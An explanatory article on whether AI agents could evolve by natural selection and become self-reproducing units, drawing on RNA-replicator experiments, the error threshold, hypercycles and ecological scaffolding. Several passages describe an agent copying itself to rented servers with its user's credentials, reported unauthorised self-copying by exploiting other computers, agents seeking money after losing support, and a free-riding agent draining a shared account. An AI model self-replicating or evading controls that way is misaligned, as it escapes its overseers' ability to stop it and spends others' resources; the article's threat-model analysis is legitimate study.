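# When could AI copying, variation and selection combine into self-sustaining units?

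## Who copies, varies and selects AI systems today?

A population evolves by natural selection when some members leave more descendants than others and pass on the traits that gave them the advantage. Biologists developed the theory to explain plants and animals, but it can also apply to things that are not alive. AI systems already partly fit it. Developers release many versions of their models, run more copies of the ones that do well, and retire the rest. People perform or pay for nearly all of this work, whereas living things contain much of what they need to reproduce. Several times in the history of life, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call this a transition in individuality, and some now ask whether AI systems could go through one.

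### The conditions for natural selection

The usual short statement of the theory of natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970). On his account, a population evolves by natural selection if its members differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). Lewontin didn't specify the mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. He also didn't require a struggle over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

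Some invented numbers make the example concrete. Suppose strain A divides every 20 minutes and strain B every 30. In an hour one A cell becomes eight and one B cell becomes four. If p is A's share of the population at the start, and W_A and W_B are the average numbers of descendants per cell, then A's share an hour later is

p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

Strain A's share rises from one half to two-thirds after one hour, four-fifths after two and eight-ninths after three. Strain B also grows, but more slowly.

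The formula assumes perfect copying. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his introduction to the philosophy of biology, Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that noisy inheritance can cancel the effect of selection. If taller individuals leave slightly more offspring, but those offspring are shorter than their parents, the population may stay the same. He also notes that variation need not be random, since selection can work on new traits that already tend in a useful direction. So the fact that people mostly change software on purpose doesn't by itself rule out applying the theory to it.

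A collection of things that meets Lewontin's conditions is a Darwinian population, and a member that reproduces as one unit is a Darwinian individual. Bourrat (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, defines Darwinian individuals by discreteness, reproduction and heredity. They can contain other Darwinian individuals. For example, a honeybee colony produces daughter colonies that resemble it, and the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that the colony, the bee and the bee's cells all take some part in natural selection.

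Richard Dawkins introduced the term replicator for "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A replicator's structure carries over into its copies, but the replicator need not do any of the copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) illustrates this with a photocopier. People care about the text on the page, although the machine does all the copying. Genes likewise depend on molecular machinery in the cell. For AI, the copying machinery includes hardware, a running model, accounts and money. The selection machinery, meaning whatever determines which variants get copied, can belong to someone else.

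### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and pursue a task over many steps. It has three parts, which people can copy separately.

A model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, are large. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post by the pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax, puts a model of 500 billion parameters at about one terabyte. Most users of the leading models send requests to a company that runs them and never hold the weights themselves.

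The agent framework is the software that connects the model to files, a browser and other tools. The programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, a widely used framework that anyone can download. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) explains that OpenClaw runs in the background on a user's machine and becomes active at regular intervals to check for tasks. In March 2026 its public code contained about 8,000 files, and other programmers had made some 51,000 forks, which are separate copies that their owners can alter.

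The agent files are short texts that hold an agent's identity, memory and instructions. The Bau Lab, a research group that has run several OpenClaw agents, writes in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that an agent starts every session by reading SOUL.md, the file that sets out its personality and values. According to eggsyntax, the files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another total roughly 50 kilobytes. A slow home connection of ten megabits a second can upload a megabyte of text in about a second, but would take more than nine days to upload a terabyte of weights.

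### One agent's life

A person starts each OpenClaw agent. Researchers at the Bau Lab launched each of theirs with a single command, on machines rented from a cloud company. The agents then installed tools, fixed bugs and wrote down what they had learned, so their files soon differed from the ones they started with.

Reproduction can be nearly as simple. In eggsyntax's example, a user named Alice creates an agent, BobClaw, and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a server rental company. While she sleeps, BobClaw logs in with her credentials, sets up a server, downloads OpenClaw from its public repository, copies over SOUL.md and the other agent files, and starts a second agent with the same personality.

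BobClaw reproduced in the sense that it issued the commands that created the second agent. But Alice ordered it to do so and paid for it through her account. DigitalOcean supplied the computer, and volunteers had written and published the framework. The model's weights did not move. Both agents can send requests to the same model, running on the servers of a company that may not know about either agent. If Alice finds the second agent useless, she deletes it.

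The table shows who usually does what for each part. In the first row, fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and merging means combining the weights of several models into one.

| Part | Who copies it | Who varies it | Who selects among versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer and its cloud suppliers; for openly published models, anyone with the storage | The developer, by training; for openly published models, also outsiders, by fine-tuning and merging | Developers, largely by benchmark scores; buyers, by what they pay for |
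| Agent framework | Anyone who downloads the code | Programmers, often with AI assistance | Maintainers, who accept or refuse changes; users, who install one framework and not another |
| Agent files | The user, or the agent on the user's order | The user and the agent | The user, who keeps some agents and deletes others |

In every row of the table, someone copies, someone varies and someone selects. One party can do all three for a single part, as when a developer copies, trains and selects its own weights, or a user copies, edits and selects agent files. In BobClaw's case, though, different people control the three parts, and the agent controls none of them. One part can also succeed while another fails. For example, a model can sell well while users delete most of the agents that call on it. A user can also move an agent's files from one company's model to another's, and the agent may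 then behave differently even though its files are unchanged. This is a digital version of noisy inheritance. The files copy perfectly, but the behaviour users judge an agent by depends on files, framework and weights together, and nobody copies that combination as a whole.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, the Indian medical researchers Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators ask whether an AI deployment contains "a functional evolutionary loop". Their checklist covers autonomous copying, lasting inheritance of things such as prompts and memories, some means of variation, selection pressures, and access to the outside world. The selection pressures range from benchmarks and user engagement to market performance and the evasion of controls. The checklist is sensible, but it applies to the whole system around a model. A deployment could therefore score highly on inheritance,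 variation and selection even if a developer, a cloud company and customers each ran part of the loop and any of the three could break it by stopping.

Godfrey-Smith treats whether a process is Darwinian as a matter of degree, though some would say that one involving so many people is not Darwinian at all. In *Evolution and Natural Selection* he separates cases where successful variants spread by reproducing from cases where a central mechanism keeps them. Learning by trial and error belongs to the second group, because something in the brain registers a good result and generates similar behaviour later, while the successful action does not itself produce more actions. A developer who tests several versions of a model and builds the next release on the best one is doing something close to this. When thousands of users share the files of an agent that works, the process looks more like reproduction.

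### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on evolvable AI, their term for AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, describes two settings. In the breeder regime, people set the criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle and wheat. In the ecosystem regime, what gets copied depends on what survives in an open environment, without anyone in control.

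Most AI development today belongs to the breeder regime. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, treats benchmark scores as the trait that the breeders of AI select. Markets fit this regime less neatly, because no single buyer sets the criteria and a developer's models may drift towards whatever customers reward. But the buyers are people, and the developer can withdraw a model from sale, so people still control copying. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the three scientists overstate how near AI is to the ecosystem regime, and they defend their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

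Control over copying and control over selection can shift separately, as a small experiment in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) shows. In ordinary evolutionary computing, a programmer's scoring rule ranks the candidate programs, and the best ones supply the next generation. Schmidgall and Hays removed the score and set up a row of 32 slots, each with room for one small neural network that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. A network disappeared if its pole fell. While it survived, it had some chance at every time step of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in an empty neighbouring slot.

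The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped its pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. The environment, which the experimenters had designed, selected this network without anyone picking it. But the routine that made the copies was a fixed part of the experimenters' program, and the networks could neither change it nor carry it elsewhere.

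### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Many biological replicators are in the same position as those networks. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) classifies reproducing things by where their machinery of reproduction is. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has the machinery inside it, although it still needs food and tolerable surroundings. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, consists of parts that can themselves reproduce, in this case cells. A scaffolded reproducer depends on machinery outside itself. A virus multiplies only by entering a cell and inducing it to make more viruses, and a chromosome multiplies only because a cell copies it. Some cases are borderline, such as mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. They descend from free-living bacteria and retain some ability to reproduce on their own schedule.

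Scaffolded reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to be copied, can still evolve. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied RNA molecules with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Mutant molecules that replicated faster took over. Without any added chemical, the original type and one mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double, while the mutant, which was resistant, took 2.0.

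Duplicating weights or agent files seems to count as reproduction for evolutionary purposes, even though nothing physical passes from the old copy to the new one. The philosopher James Griesemer holds that reproduction requires parents to contribute matter to their offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, answers with the example of retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. The infected cell makes every part of a new virus particle, so the parent passes on its form but, accidents aside, no material. Retroviruses still evolve, so evolution does not seem to require parents to contribute matter.

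Today's AI systems are therefore scaffolded reproducers. Weights resemble a chromosome because they sit in storage until something else copies them. An agent has parts but is not a collective reproducer, because the parts of a collective can reproduce largely by their own resources, and an agent's weights, framework and files cannot. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but even those systems relied on machines that people had built and electricity that people paid for.

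A running agent is nonetheless an unusual member of the class, because it can search for the machinery it depends on. The essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* contrasts a virus, which drifts until it meets a suitable cell, with a person who needs a hammer and goes to look for one. BobClaw depends on outside machinery about as heavily as a virus does, but it can search as the person does. If DigitalOcean refused to host it, it could try another host, and its files would work with another company's model. If agents outlive their users' support, eggsyntax expects them to start looking for money too.

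A bacterium and an AI lineage both depend on their surroundings, so that dependence doesn't distinguish them. When a bacterium divides, its instructions and the equipment for copying them go into the daughter cells together, but others copy an AI lineage's parts one at a time, for their own reasons. What would make the lineage copy itself as a unit, passing its files, its framework, a working model and the means to pay for them to each new copy?

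## How did biological replicators become bundled into organisms?

The first replicators probably had no cells. Many researchers think they were molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. RNA can store information in its sequence, and some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, also speed up chemical reactions. Each molecule, loose in a pool or on a rock, would have reproduced or failed to reproduce separately from its neighbours. The usual explanation of how such molecules came to reproduce together starts with a limit on how much information one molecule could hold.

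### The limit on length

The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit in 1971. Imagine a best sequence, L units long, that replicates s times as fast as any of its mutants. If each unit has a probability u of a copying error, a whole copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is roughly e^(−uL). The best sequence therefore produces perfect copies of itself at s·e^(−uL) times the rate at which mutants multiply. When that number falls below one, mutants crowd out the best sequence even though it is the fittest. Setting the number equal to one gives the error threshold, the greatest length that selection can maintain:

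L ≈ ln(s)/u

If the best sequence replicates about 2.7 times as fast as the rest (so ln(s) is 1) and copying gets one unit in 100 wrong, the limit is 100 units. Better copying raises this limit more than greater fitness does. Halving the error rate doubles it to 200, while doubling s raises it only to about 170.

*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) describes an error rate of 1% as already optimistic for early RNA. A strand of 100 RNA units could encode a protein of only 33 amino acids. Modern cells copy far more accurately because they have specialised enzymes, but the instructions for those enzymes are much longer than 100 units. Eigen's paradox is that a genome needed accurate copying to grow long, but already had to be long to encode the enzymes for accurate copying.

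The formula is too strict in one respect, because it treats every mutation as harmful. Many mutations don't change a ribozyme's folded shape, which largely determines what the ribozyme does. When Szathmáry's group allowed for this in two well-studied ribozymes, the tolerable error rate rose from 3.3% to 5.3% in one and from 4.2% to 14.4% in the other. Szilágyi and colleagues estimated the threshold for 305 known ribozymes and other functional RNAs. Selection could maintain all of them at the 1% error rate of the best RNA-copying ribozyme then available.

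So the threshold probably did not rule out single ribozymes, but an early cell would have needed several kinds working together. Joining them into one long molecule runs into the same threshold. Separate short molecules avoid it, but they compete for the same raw materials, and the fastest to replicate can displace the others.

### Parasites and the hypercycle

Suppose one of the molecules is, or encodes, a copying enzyme. The enzyme copies any molecule that has a certain short tag in its sequence. A mutant that keeps the tag but loses the instructions for the enzyme still gets copied, and usually faster because it is shorter. Such a molecule is a parasite, because it needs the enzyme to replicate but does nothing to supply it. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules*, a review of this problem, describes the result as "survival of the shortest".

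A replicator would be protected from parasites if the enzyme checked the whole sequence before copying it, since any deletion would then block replication. But Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that such protection would not last. Checking the whole sequence uses energy and brings no benefit while parasites are absent, so variants with a shorter tag replace the protected ones, and parasites follow. In a well-mixed population, the parasites then multiply until nothing makes the enzyme, and then they die out too. The argument assumes mutation and a limited energy supply but does not depend on the chemistry of RNA, so it applies to any replicators that share a copier which recognises them by only part of their structure.

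Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster hoped that a cycle of mutual help would hold the molecules together. In their hypercycle, each molecule replicates with help from the one before it: A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. In a simplified version, the concentration x_i of each member changes according to

dx_i/dt = x_i(k_i x_(i−1) − φ)

where k_i measures how well the molecule uses its predecessor's help and φ is the dilution that keeps the total constant. No member can run away from the others, because each one's growth depends on its predecessor.

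A mutant that receives help without passing it on can break the cycle. Suppose B′ is a mutant of B that responds better to A but does not help C. B and B′ both grow in proportion to the amount of A and are diluted equally, so the ratio of B′ to B grows at the rate (k_B′ − k_B)x_A. This rate is positive whenever B′ responds better to A, whether or not B′ helps C. As B disappears, C no longer receives help and the cycle breaks. The biologist John Maynard Smith raised this objection in 1979, pointing out that the help each molecule gives is altruistic and that selection among molecules does not preserve it.

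Hypercycles also have a size problem. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, report that with five or more members, concentrations swing so widely that chance can eliminate one member and cause the rest to die out. Four members, however, are too few to hold the information the cycle was meant to preserve. When they wrote, no laboratory had demonstrated a true hypercycle.

In some computer models, the molecules do better when they are placed on a surface, where they interact only with near neighbours. Hypercycles there can form rotating spirals that survive parasites arriving far from the centre. In the simulations in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016), strong parasites even led indirectly to better replication. So the helpers need some arrangement that keeps the benefits of their help mostly among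 themselves, but it may not have to be a membrane.

### Selection among compartments

In 1987 Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter proposed a model in which compartments provide that arrangement without a cycle of mutual help. Small groups of molecules replicate inside compartments. A compartment divides when it reaches a certain size, and its molecules go to the two daughters at random. Compartments with a useful mixture of molecules grow and divide faster than the others.

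Suppose a compartment needs two kinds of molecule, A and B, to grow. It contains large, equal numbers of both, and each daughter compartment starts with four molecules drawn at random. The chance that all four are A is (1/2)^4, or one in sixteen, and the chance that all four are B is the same. One daughter in eight therefore lacks one of the two kinds and cannot grow, so selection among compartments removes it.

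Now suppose A copies faster than B, so that by the time of division A makes up three-quarters of the molecules. The table compares the daughters in the two cases.

| Daughter's molecules | A and B equally common in the parent | A three times as common as B |
|---|---|---|
| Four A | 6% | 32% |
| Three A, one B | 25% | 42% |
| Two A, two B | 38% | 21% |
| One A, three B | 25% | 5% |
| Four B | 6% | 0.4% |

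Inside each compartment, A keeps increasing relative to B, and nearly a third of the daughters in the last column have lost B. But about a quarter have at least as many B as A, by chance. If these grow fastest, they supply most of the next generation, and the balance recovers. Szathmáry and Demeter called this the stochastic corrector model because random variation among the daughters allows selection to correct the shift towards A.

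The correction works best with few molecules. If each daughter received 20 instead of four, and the parent held equal numbers of each kind, only about one in 500,000 would lack a kind, but the daughters would also resemble one another much more closely, leaving less variation for selection to act on when A is taking over. When there are many kinds of molecule, however, small numbers make it likely that a daughter will lack one. If a compartment needed four kinds and each daughter still received four molecules, only 9% of daughters would have the full set. Hubai and Kun (2016), in *Maximal gene number maintainable by stochastic correction*, call the resulting limit on the number of separate genes the second error threshold. Compartments also don't make copying more accurate, so Eigen's original limit still applies to every molecule inside them.

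### Experiments with RNA in droplets

Szathmáry later helped test the idea with real molecules in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites* (Matsumura, Kun and colleagues, 2016). The researchers used the copying enzyme of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In one of Spiegelman's experiments with the same enzyme, the virus's RNA had lost 83% of its length. The researchers gave the enzyme an RNA that contained a ribozyme. The ribozyme cut another molecule and made that molecule glow orange, which showed where the ribozyme was working.

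Researchers ran the experiment in three ways. In the first, the RNA replicated in a single volume of liquid. In the second, they divided the liquid into about a million droplets, each 28 micrometres across, let the RNA replicate for three hours, pooled the droplets and started again with a small sample. The third was the same as the second, except that a machine sorted the droplets and kept only those that glowed orange.

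Parasites eliminated the ribozyme by round 4 in the single volume and by about round 7 in the unsorted droplets. Among unsorted droplets with replicated RNA, the share with a working ribozyme fell from over 87% in round 1 to under 0.05% in round 9. With sorting, it was still above 86%. Sorting also worked when parasites began in the majority. When the researchers started with four parasites for every ribozyme, using a parasite that copied 1.46 times as fast as the ribozyme, the ribozyme's share of the RNA rose from 19% to 92% in three rounds.

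Dividing the molecules into groups was therefore not enough. Groups with working ribozymes also had to contribute more to the next round, and in this experiment a sorting machine ensured that they did. Matsumura and colleagues argue that the same selection could have happened in nature wherever useful molecules increased their own group's output, for instance by copying the other RNA in the group. The experiment supports the logic of that claim but does not show that such groups existed on the early Earth.

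The number of molecules per droplet mattered, as in the worked example. Ribozymes made up 28% of the RNA after the round when droplets started with an average of 6.9 molecules, but 83% when they started with an average of 0.6. At the lower average, about three-quarters of the occupied droplets would have started with a single molecule, so most parasites had no ribozyme to exploit. In the theory presented in *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization* (2018), too, the outcome depends on two quantities, the size of the compartments and the parasites' relative copying speed. Sorting still did not remove all the parasites. In the researchers' model, the most common surviving parasites copied only 1.18 times as fast as the ribozyme, slowly enough that their droplets still glowed.

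The droplets also never reproduced, because the researchers pooled their contents after every round. Selection acted on the droplets as groups, but they had no offspring, so none of them was a Darwinian individual.

In the next experiment, the RNA had to encode its own copying enzyme. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, began with one RNA that did so. They supplied the bacterial machinery that translates RNA into protein. After every five hours of replication, they diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred hard, so that droplets fused, split and exchanged molecules. The experiment ran for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours.

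Parasites appeared when RNAs lost parts of the enzyme's gene. The lineages' numbers rose and fell sharply for most of the experiment, but five lineages coexisted over roughly the last 50 rounds: three hosts, which encoded an enzyme, and two parasites, which did not. To find out which enzymes copied which RNAs, the researchers blocked replication while one host made its enzyme, then added another RNA and allowed copying to begin. One host's enzyme copied all five lineages. A second host relied mainly on that enzyme despite having its own, and one of the parasites relied on it entirely.

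When Mizuuchi and colleagues restarted the experiment with one RNA from each of the five lineages, four persisted for at least 22 rounds. In simulations, removing any one of those four tended to drive another extinct. The researchers could confirm only one of these effects in the laboratory, because the other RNAs they removed soon reappeared.

Whether the RNA formed a stable network depended on how the experiment was run. Yukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, took RNA from the earlier experiment and ran it for 5,000 hours in an automatic reactor that diluted the droplets more often. Diversity fell, and the population frequently went extinct. Yukawa and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter time the RNA had to replicate between dilutions. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing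 Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) puts more emphasis on the gentle but continuous stirring, which mixed the RNAs more often.

The five lineages in the 2022 experiment depended on one another but did not form a unit. Each still left its own number of copies, and a droplet that held all five could not pass on that combination.

### Shared reproductive fate

Parts become an evolutionary unit when they are copied together or not at all. The simplest way to achieve this with two genes is to join them end to end, as in a chromosome. The disadvantage is that the joined molecule takes longer to copy than either gene would alone.

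Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, observed two RNA replicators become joined in a single molecule. They started with two RNAs that depended on each other, one encoding the copying enzyme and the other encoding an enzyme that made one of RNA's four building blocks. After 79 rounds in droplets, some molecules carried both genes. Two mutations appeared in 89% of the joined molecules but in fewer than 40% of the separate RNAs for the copying enzyme. That difference suggests that the joined molecules had been replicating as a lineage for some time, rather than having just formed by chance.

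When molecules were plentiful, the joined RNA replicated less than a tenth as much as the separate pair and remained rare. But when the researchers cut the starting concentration of all three RNAs to a tenth, replication of the separate RNAs fell 8.7-fold and 13-fold, while that of the joined RNA fell only 1.3-fold. The joined RNA now replicated more than the separate RNA for the copying enzyme. At low concentrations a droplet often contains one partner without the other, the same accident that ruined one daughter in eight in the worked example. The joined RNA always carries both partners, so bundling became an advantage when molecules were scarce.

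### Relatives and strangers

Later transitions in individuality involved whole cells and organisms. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains that the biologist David Queller divides them into two types. In a fraternal transition the parts are relatives, like the cells of an animal or the bees in a colony. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated, like the bacterium that became the mitochondrion and the cell that took it in. Joining two different genes is also an egalitarian transition.

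Relatives have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, a gene that makes its bearer help others can spread if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Genetically identical cells have an r of 1, so a skin cell can give up all chance of leaving descendants beyond the body if the egg or sperm cells gain more than it loses. The partners in an egalitarian union are unrelated and don't gain in this way from each other's offspring, so each has to keep reproducing. They benefit from the union in other ways, such as by combining abilities that neither has alone.

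Most animals start life as a single cell, a bottleneck that keeps their cells closely related. If k randomly chosen cells found each new group, then on average 1/k of the variation in a trait lies between groups and the rest lies within them. With four founders, three-quarters of the variation is within groups, where cheats can compete against cooperators. A group with one founder has no variation at first, so the descendants of a cheat have no cooperators to exploit.

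Mutations bring back conflict between cells as the body grows. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) gives the example of cancer, in which cells multiply in ways that harm the body. Their advantage lasts only until the body dies, and the immune system destroys many of them earlier. Many animals also set aside, early in development, the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so a mutant cell elsewhere in the body cannot pass its genes to the next generation.

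Egalitarian unions need other controls, since two unrelated lineages cannot descend from one founder. In most animals, offspring inherit mitochondria only from the egg, which prevents competition between the mitochondria of two parents. Many mitochondrial genes have also moved into the cell's nucleus, and Turney notes that this enforces the union. A mitochondrion that left the cell would lack genes it needed to live alone.

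In a 2015 review, Stuart West and colleagues separate the formation of a cooperative group from its conversion into an individual. A wolf pack has gone through only the first stage. Its members hunt together, but any of them can leave and breed elsewhere. In the second stage, the members come to depend on one another and lose most opportunities for conflict. The biologist Richard Michod describes this as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the whole. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* similarly describes fitness as being exported to the higher level, with selection no longer acting on the parts individually.

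Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, object to the idea that the fitness of wholes diverges from the fitness of their parts. If every colony of 100 cells leaves two colonies of 100 cells, the numbers of colonies and cells both double, so the two measures of fitness agree over a full life cycle. The transition instead changes how a cell can leave more descendants. Before it, a cell can do so by dividing faster than its neighbours, but afterwards, with rare exceptions, it must help the colony reproduce.

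None of this explains how the process begins. Hamilton's rule predicts cooperation once relatives live together, but it does not explain why they came to live together (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022, *Design for an Individual*). Bottlenecks and protected egg cells look like adaptations of the whole organism, but selection on whole organisms could not have produced them before such organisms existed. One proposed answer is an ecological scaffold, a structure in the surroundings that makes a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so on its own.

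### Which pressures apply to software?

The error threshold puts little pressure on AI lineages to bundle or to split. A terabyte of weights is about eight trillion bits. Eigen's formula, with ln(s) equal to 1, implies that selection could maintain a sequence of that length only if copying got fewer than one bit in eight trillion wrong. RNA copying is far too error-prone for that, but computers routinely achieve it by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, before and after a transfer and sending the file again if the two differ. Agent files are far smaller, so they are even easier to copy accurately. Most changes to them are deliberate edits, and anyone who keeps a backup can undo a bad one.

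Free-riding is a more serious possibility. Koonin and colleagues argue that parasites arise when a shared copier checks only part of what it copies, and much of the machinery for copying agents works this way. A cloud company, for example, starts a server for anyone with valid credentials, whatever the server will be used for. If ten agents drew on one account, and nine did paid work while the tenth spent the proceeds on copies of itself, the tenth would multiply fastest until the account was empty, and then all of them would stop. With separate accounts, the tenth would run out of money first and the others would continue. Separate accounts would therefore act as compartments, provided that the agents with money were the ones that got copied.

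The comparison with RNA holds only for resources that run out. Money and computing time do, but downloading a public agent framework takes nothing away from anyone else. Shorter files also barely speed up an agent's copying, and its advantage comes from skipping the work. Unlike in a pool of RNA, people can intervene, since the owner of the account can read the bill and delete the tenth agent.

The other danger that also applies to AI agents is losing a partner. A copied set of agent files is useless without a framework and a model, just as a daughter compartment is useless without B. At present an agent can download the framework and rent access to a model almost anywhere, so its situation resembles that of Ueda and colleagues' RNAs at high concentration, where separate parts did better. Carrying its own weights would make every copy vastly larger. This would become worthwhile only if model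 companies and hosts refused service so often that copies regularly arrived without a working partner.

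## Can surroundings make a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so itself?

Suppose a mutation makes a cell's daughters stick together instead of separating. The resulting clump grows as its cells divide, until it breaks up or dies. Selection could improve clumps if some left more daughter clumps than others, but at this stage only the cells reproduce. Selection among reproducing groups therefore can't explain how the first such group arose. *Ecological scaffolding*, a web page by Rainey's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares the first clump to an animal's body without eggs or sperm, which can grow but leaves no descendants.

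### Patches, food and dispersal

Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, proposed that a group's surroundings could make it reproduce as a unit before it can do so itself. In their model, food lies in separate patches. One cell lands on each patch, and its descendants multiply until the food runs low and they begin to die off. At regular intervals, something such as wind or a tide carries cells to fresh patches, where they found new groups. A patch with more living cells at that moment supplies more of these founders.

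This environment gives groups everything natural selection requires. The gaps between patches keep groups apart, so they can differ. Dispersal allows a group to leave daughter groups, and some leave more than others. Because a single cell founds each daughter group, the daughter resembles its parent. The cells don't have to stick together, signal or help one another.

In a hypothetical example, each patch has enough food for 1,024 cells. The descendants of a fast cell quadruple in number every day, while those of a slow cell double. Once a patch reaches 1,024 cells, the food is gone and half the cells die each day. The table shows how many cells are alive on four days.

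| Founders of the patch | Day 5 | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast cell | 1,024 | 256 | 128 | 32 |
| One slow cell | 32 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
| One of each | 977 fast, 31 slow | 244 fast, 8 slow | 122 fast, 4 slow | 31 fast, 1 slow |

When the two types share a patch, the fast type wins whenever dispersal happens. When each has its own patch, the fast type wins only if dispersal comes before seven and a half days, and the slow type wins if it comes later. For example, if half of 100 patches start with a fast founder and half with a slow one, dispersal on day 5 makes about 97 of the next 100 founders fast. Dispersal on day 10 makes about 97 of them slow, because most of the fast cells have starved by then.

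The slow type also needs protection from mixing. If two cells chosen at random land on every patch and dispersal comes on day 10, the slow share of the next founders drops from 97% to 86%. The slow type also declines if it makes up less than about 4% of the founders, because nearly every slow cell then shares its patch with a fast one, whereas with one founder per patch it can spread from any starting share. If cells could move freely between patches throughout the ten days, the 100 patches would act as one large pool, and fast cells would outnumber slow ones by about 45 to one when the food ran out.

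The simulations by Black and colleagues gave the same pattern. Their cells began with a growth rate that made a patch's population peak after 16.5 average cell lifetimes. Growth rates rose to the model's maximum when dispersal came every 10 lifetimes, but fell when it came every 30. The slower growth left patches with more living cells at dispersal. Varying the growing period from patch to patch made daughter patches less like their parents, which slowed this change but did not stop it. Sieber and colleagues (2021), in *On the evolutionary origins of host–microbe associations*, found a similar effect in a model of microbes living in animal hosts. Slow-growing microbes lost to fast ones within each patch, but their patches lasted longer and so produced more hosts, which carried the slow microbes to new places.

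Black and colleagues then let cells produce sterile daughters, which ate food but could neither divide nor disperse. Sterile cells disappeared when they provided no benefit. When they helped the fertile cells disperse, and dispersal happened every 30 time units, selection raised the chance of producing a sterile daughter to about 15% per division. An animal's body cells are sterile in the same sense, so the model produced a rudimentary division between body and germ cells. The groups were still not organisms, because without the patches and the dispersal events, fast-growing cells would take over and the groups would cease to exist.

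### Cheats as offspring

Rainey's group also studied the idea with bacteria. They imagined a pond where a mat of bacteria can form around each reed. When one mat sinks, cells from another can settle in its place. In the laboratory, they used glass vials instead of reeds.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses up the oxygen in a still vial of broth, except near the surface. Mutants that overproduce a glue stick together and form a mat there. Soon, new mutants arise in the mat that don't make the glue. They still benefit from the oxygen but don't use resources to make glue, so they multiply and weaken the mat until it collapses.

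In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues used the cheats as the mat's offspring. One glue-making cell founded each mat, which grew for six days. The researchers then transferred only the cheats to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce new glue-makers by mutation. A colony of the most common glue-making type founded the next mat. A lineage died out if its mat collapsed, if it had no cheats by day six, or if its cheats produced no glue-makers.

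In a trial with 120 lineages, all died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they produced cheats too late. The researchers then arranged 120 lineages in 15 populations of eight. Whenever a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. About five lineages per population failed in each generation, so lineages that reliably completed the cycle had many chances to spread.

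After ten generations, the evolved lineages left more daughter mats than their ancestors did when each competed with a marked strain, but their mats contained fewer cells. They had become better at switching between the two cell types on time, while their cheats grew no faster than before. Bourrat and colleagues point out that cells and groups multiply together over a full life cycle. The drop in cell numbers doesn't conflict with this, because the researchers counted the cells on day six, partway through the cycle.

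In one of the 15 populations, the researchers traced the improvement to a genetic switch. A mutation in a DNA repair gene caused frequent copying errors in a run of seven identical DNA letters in a gene that controls the glue. Gaining an extra letter turned glue production off, and losing it turned production back on. The repair mutation spread to all eight lineages in that population. When the researchers restored the normal repair gene, the lineage switched more slowly and less reliably.

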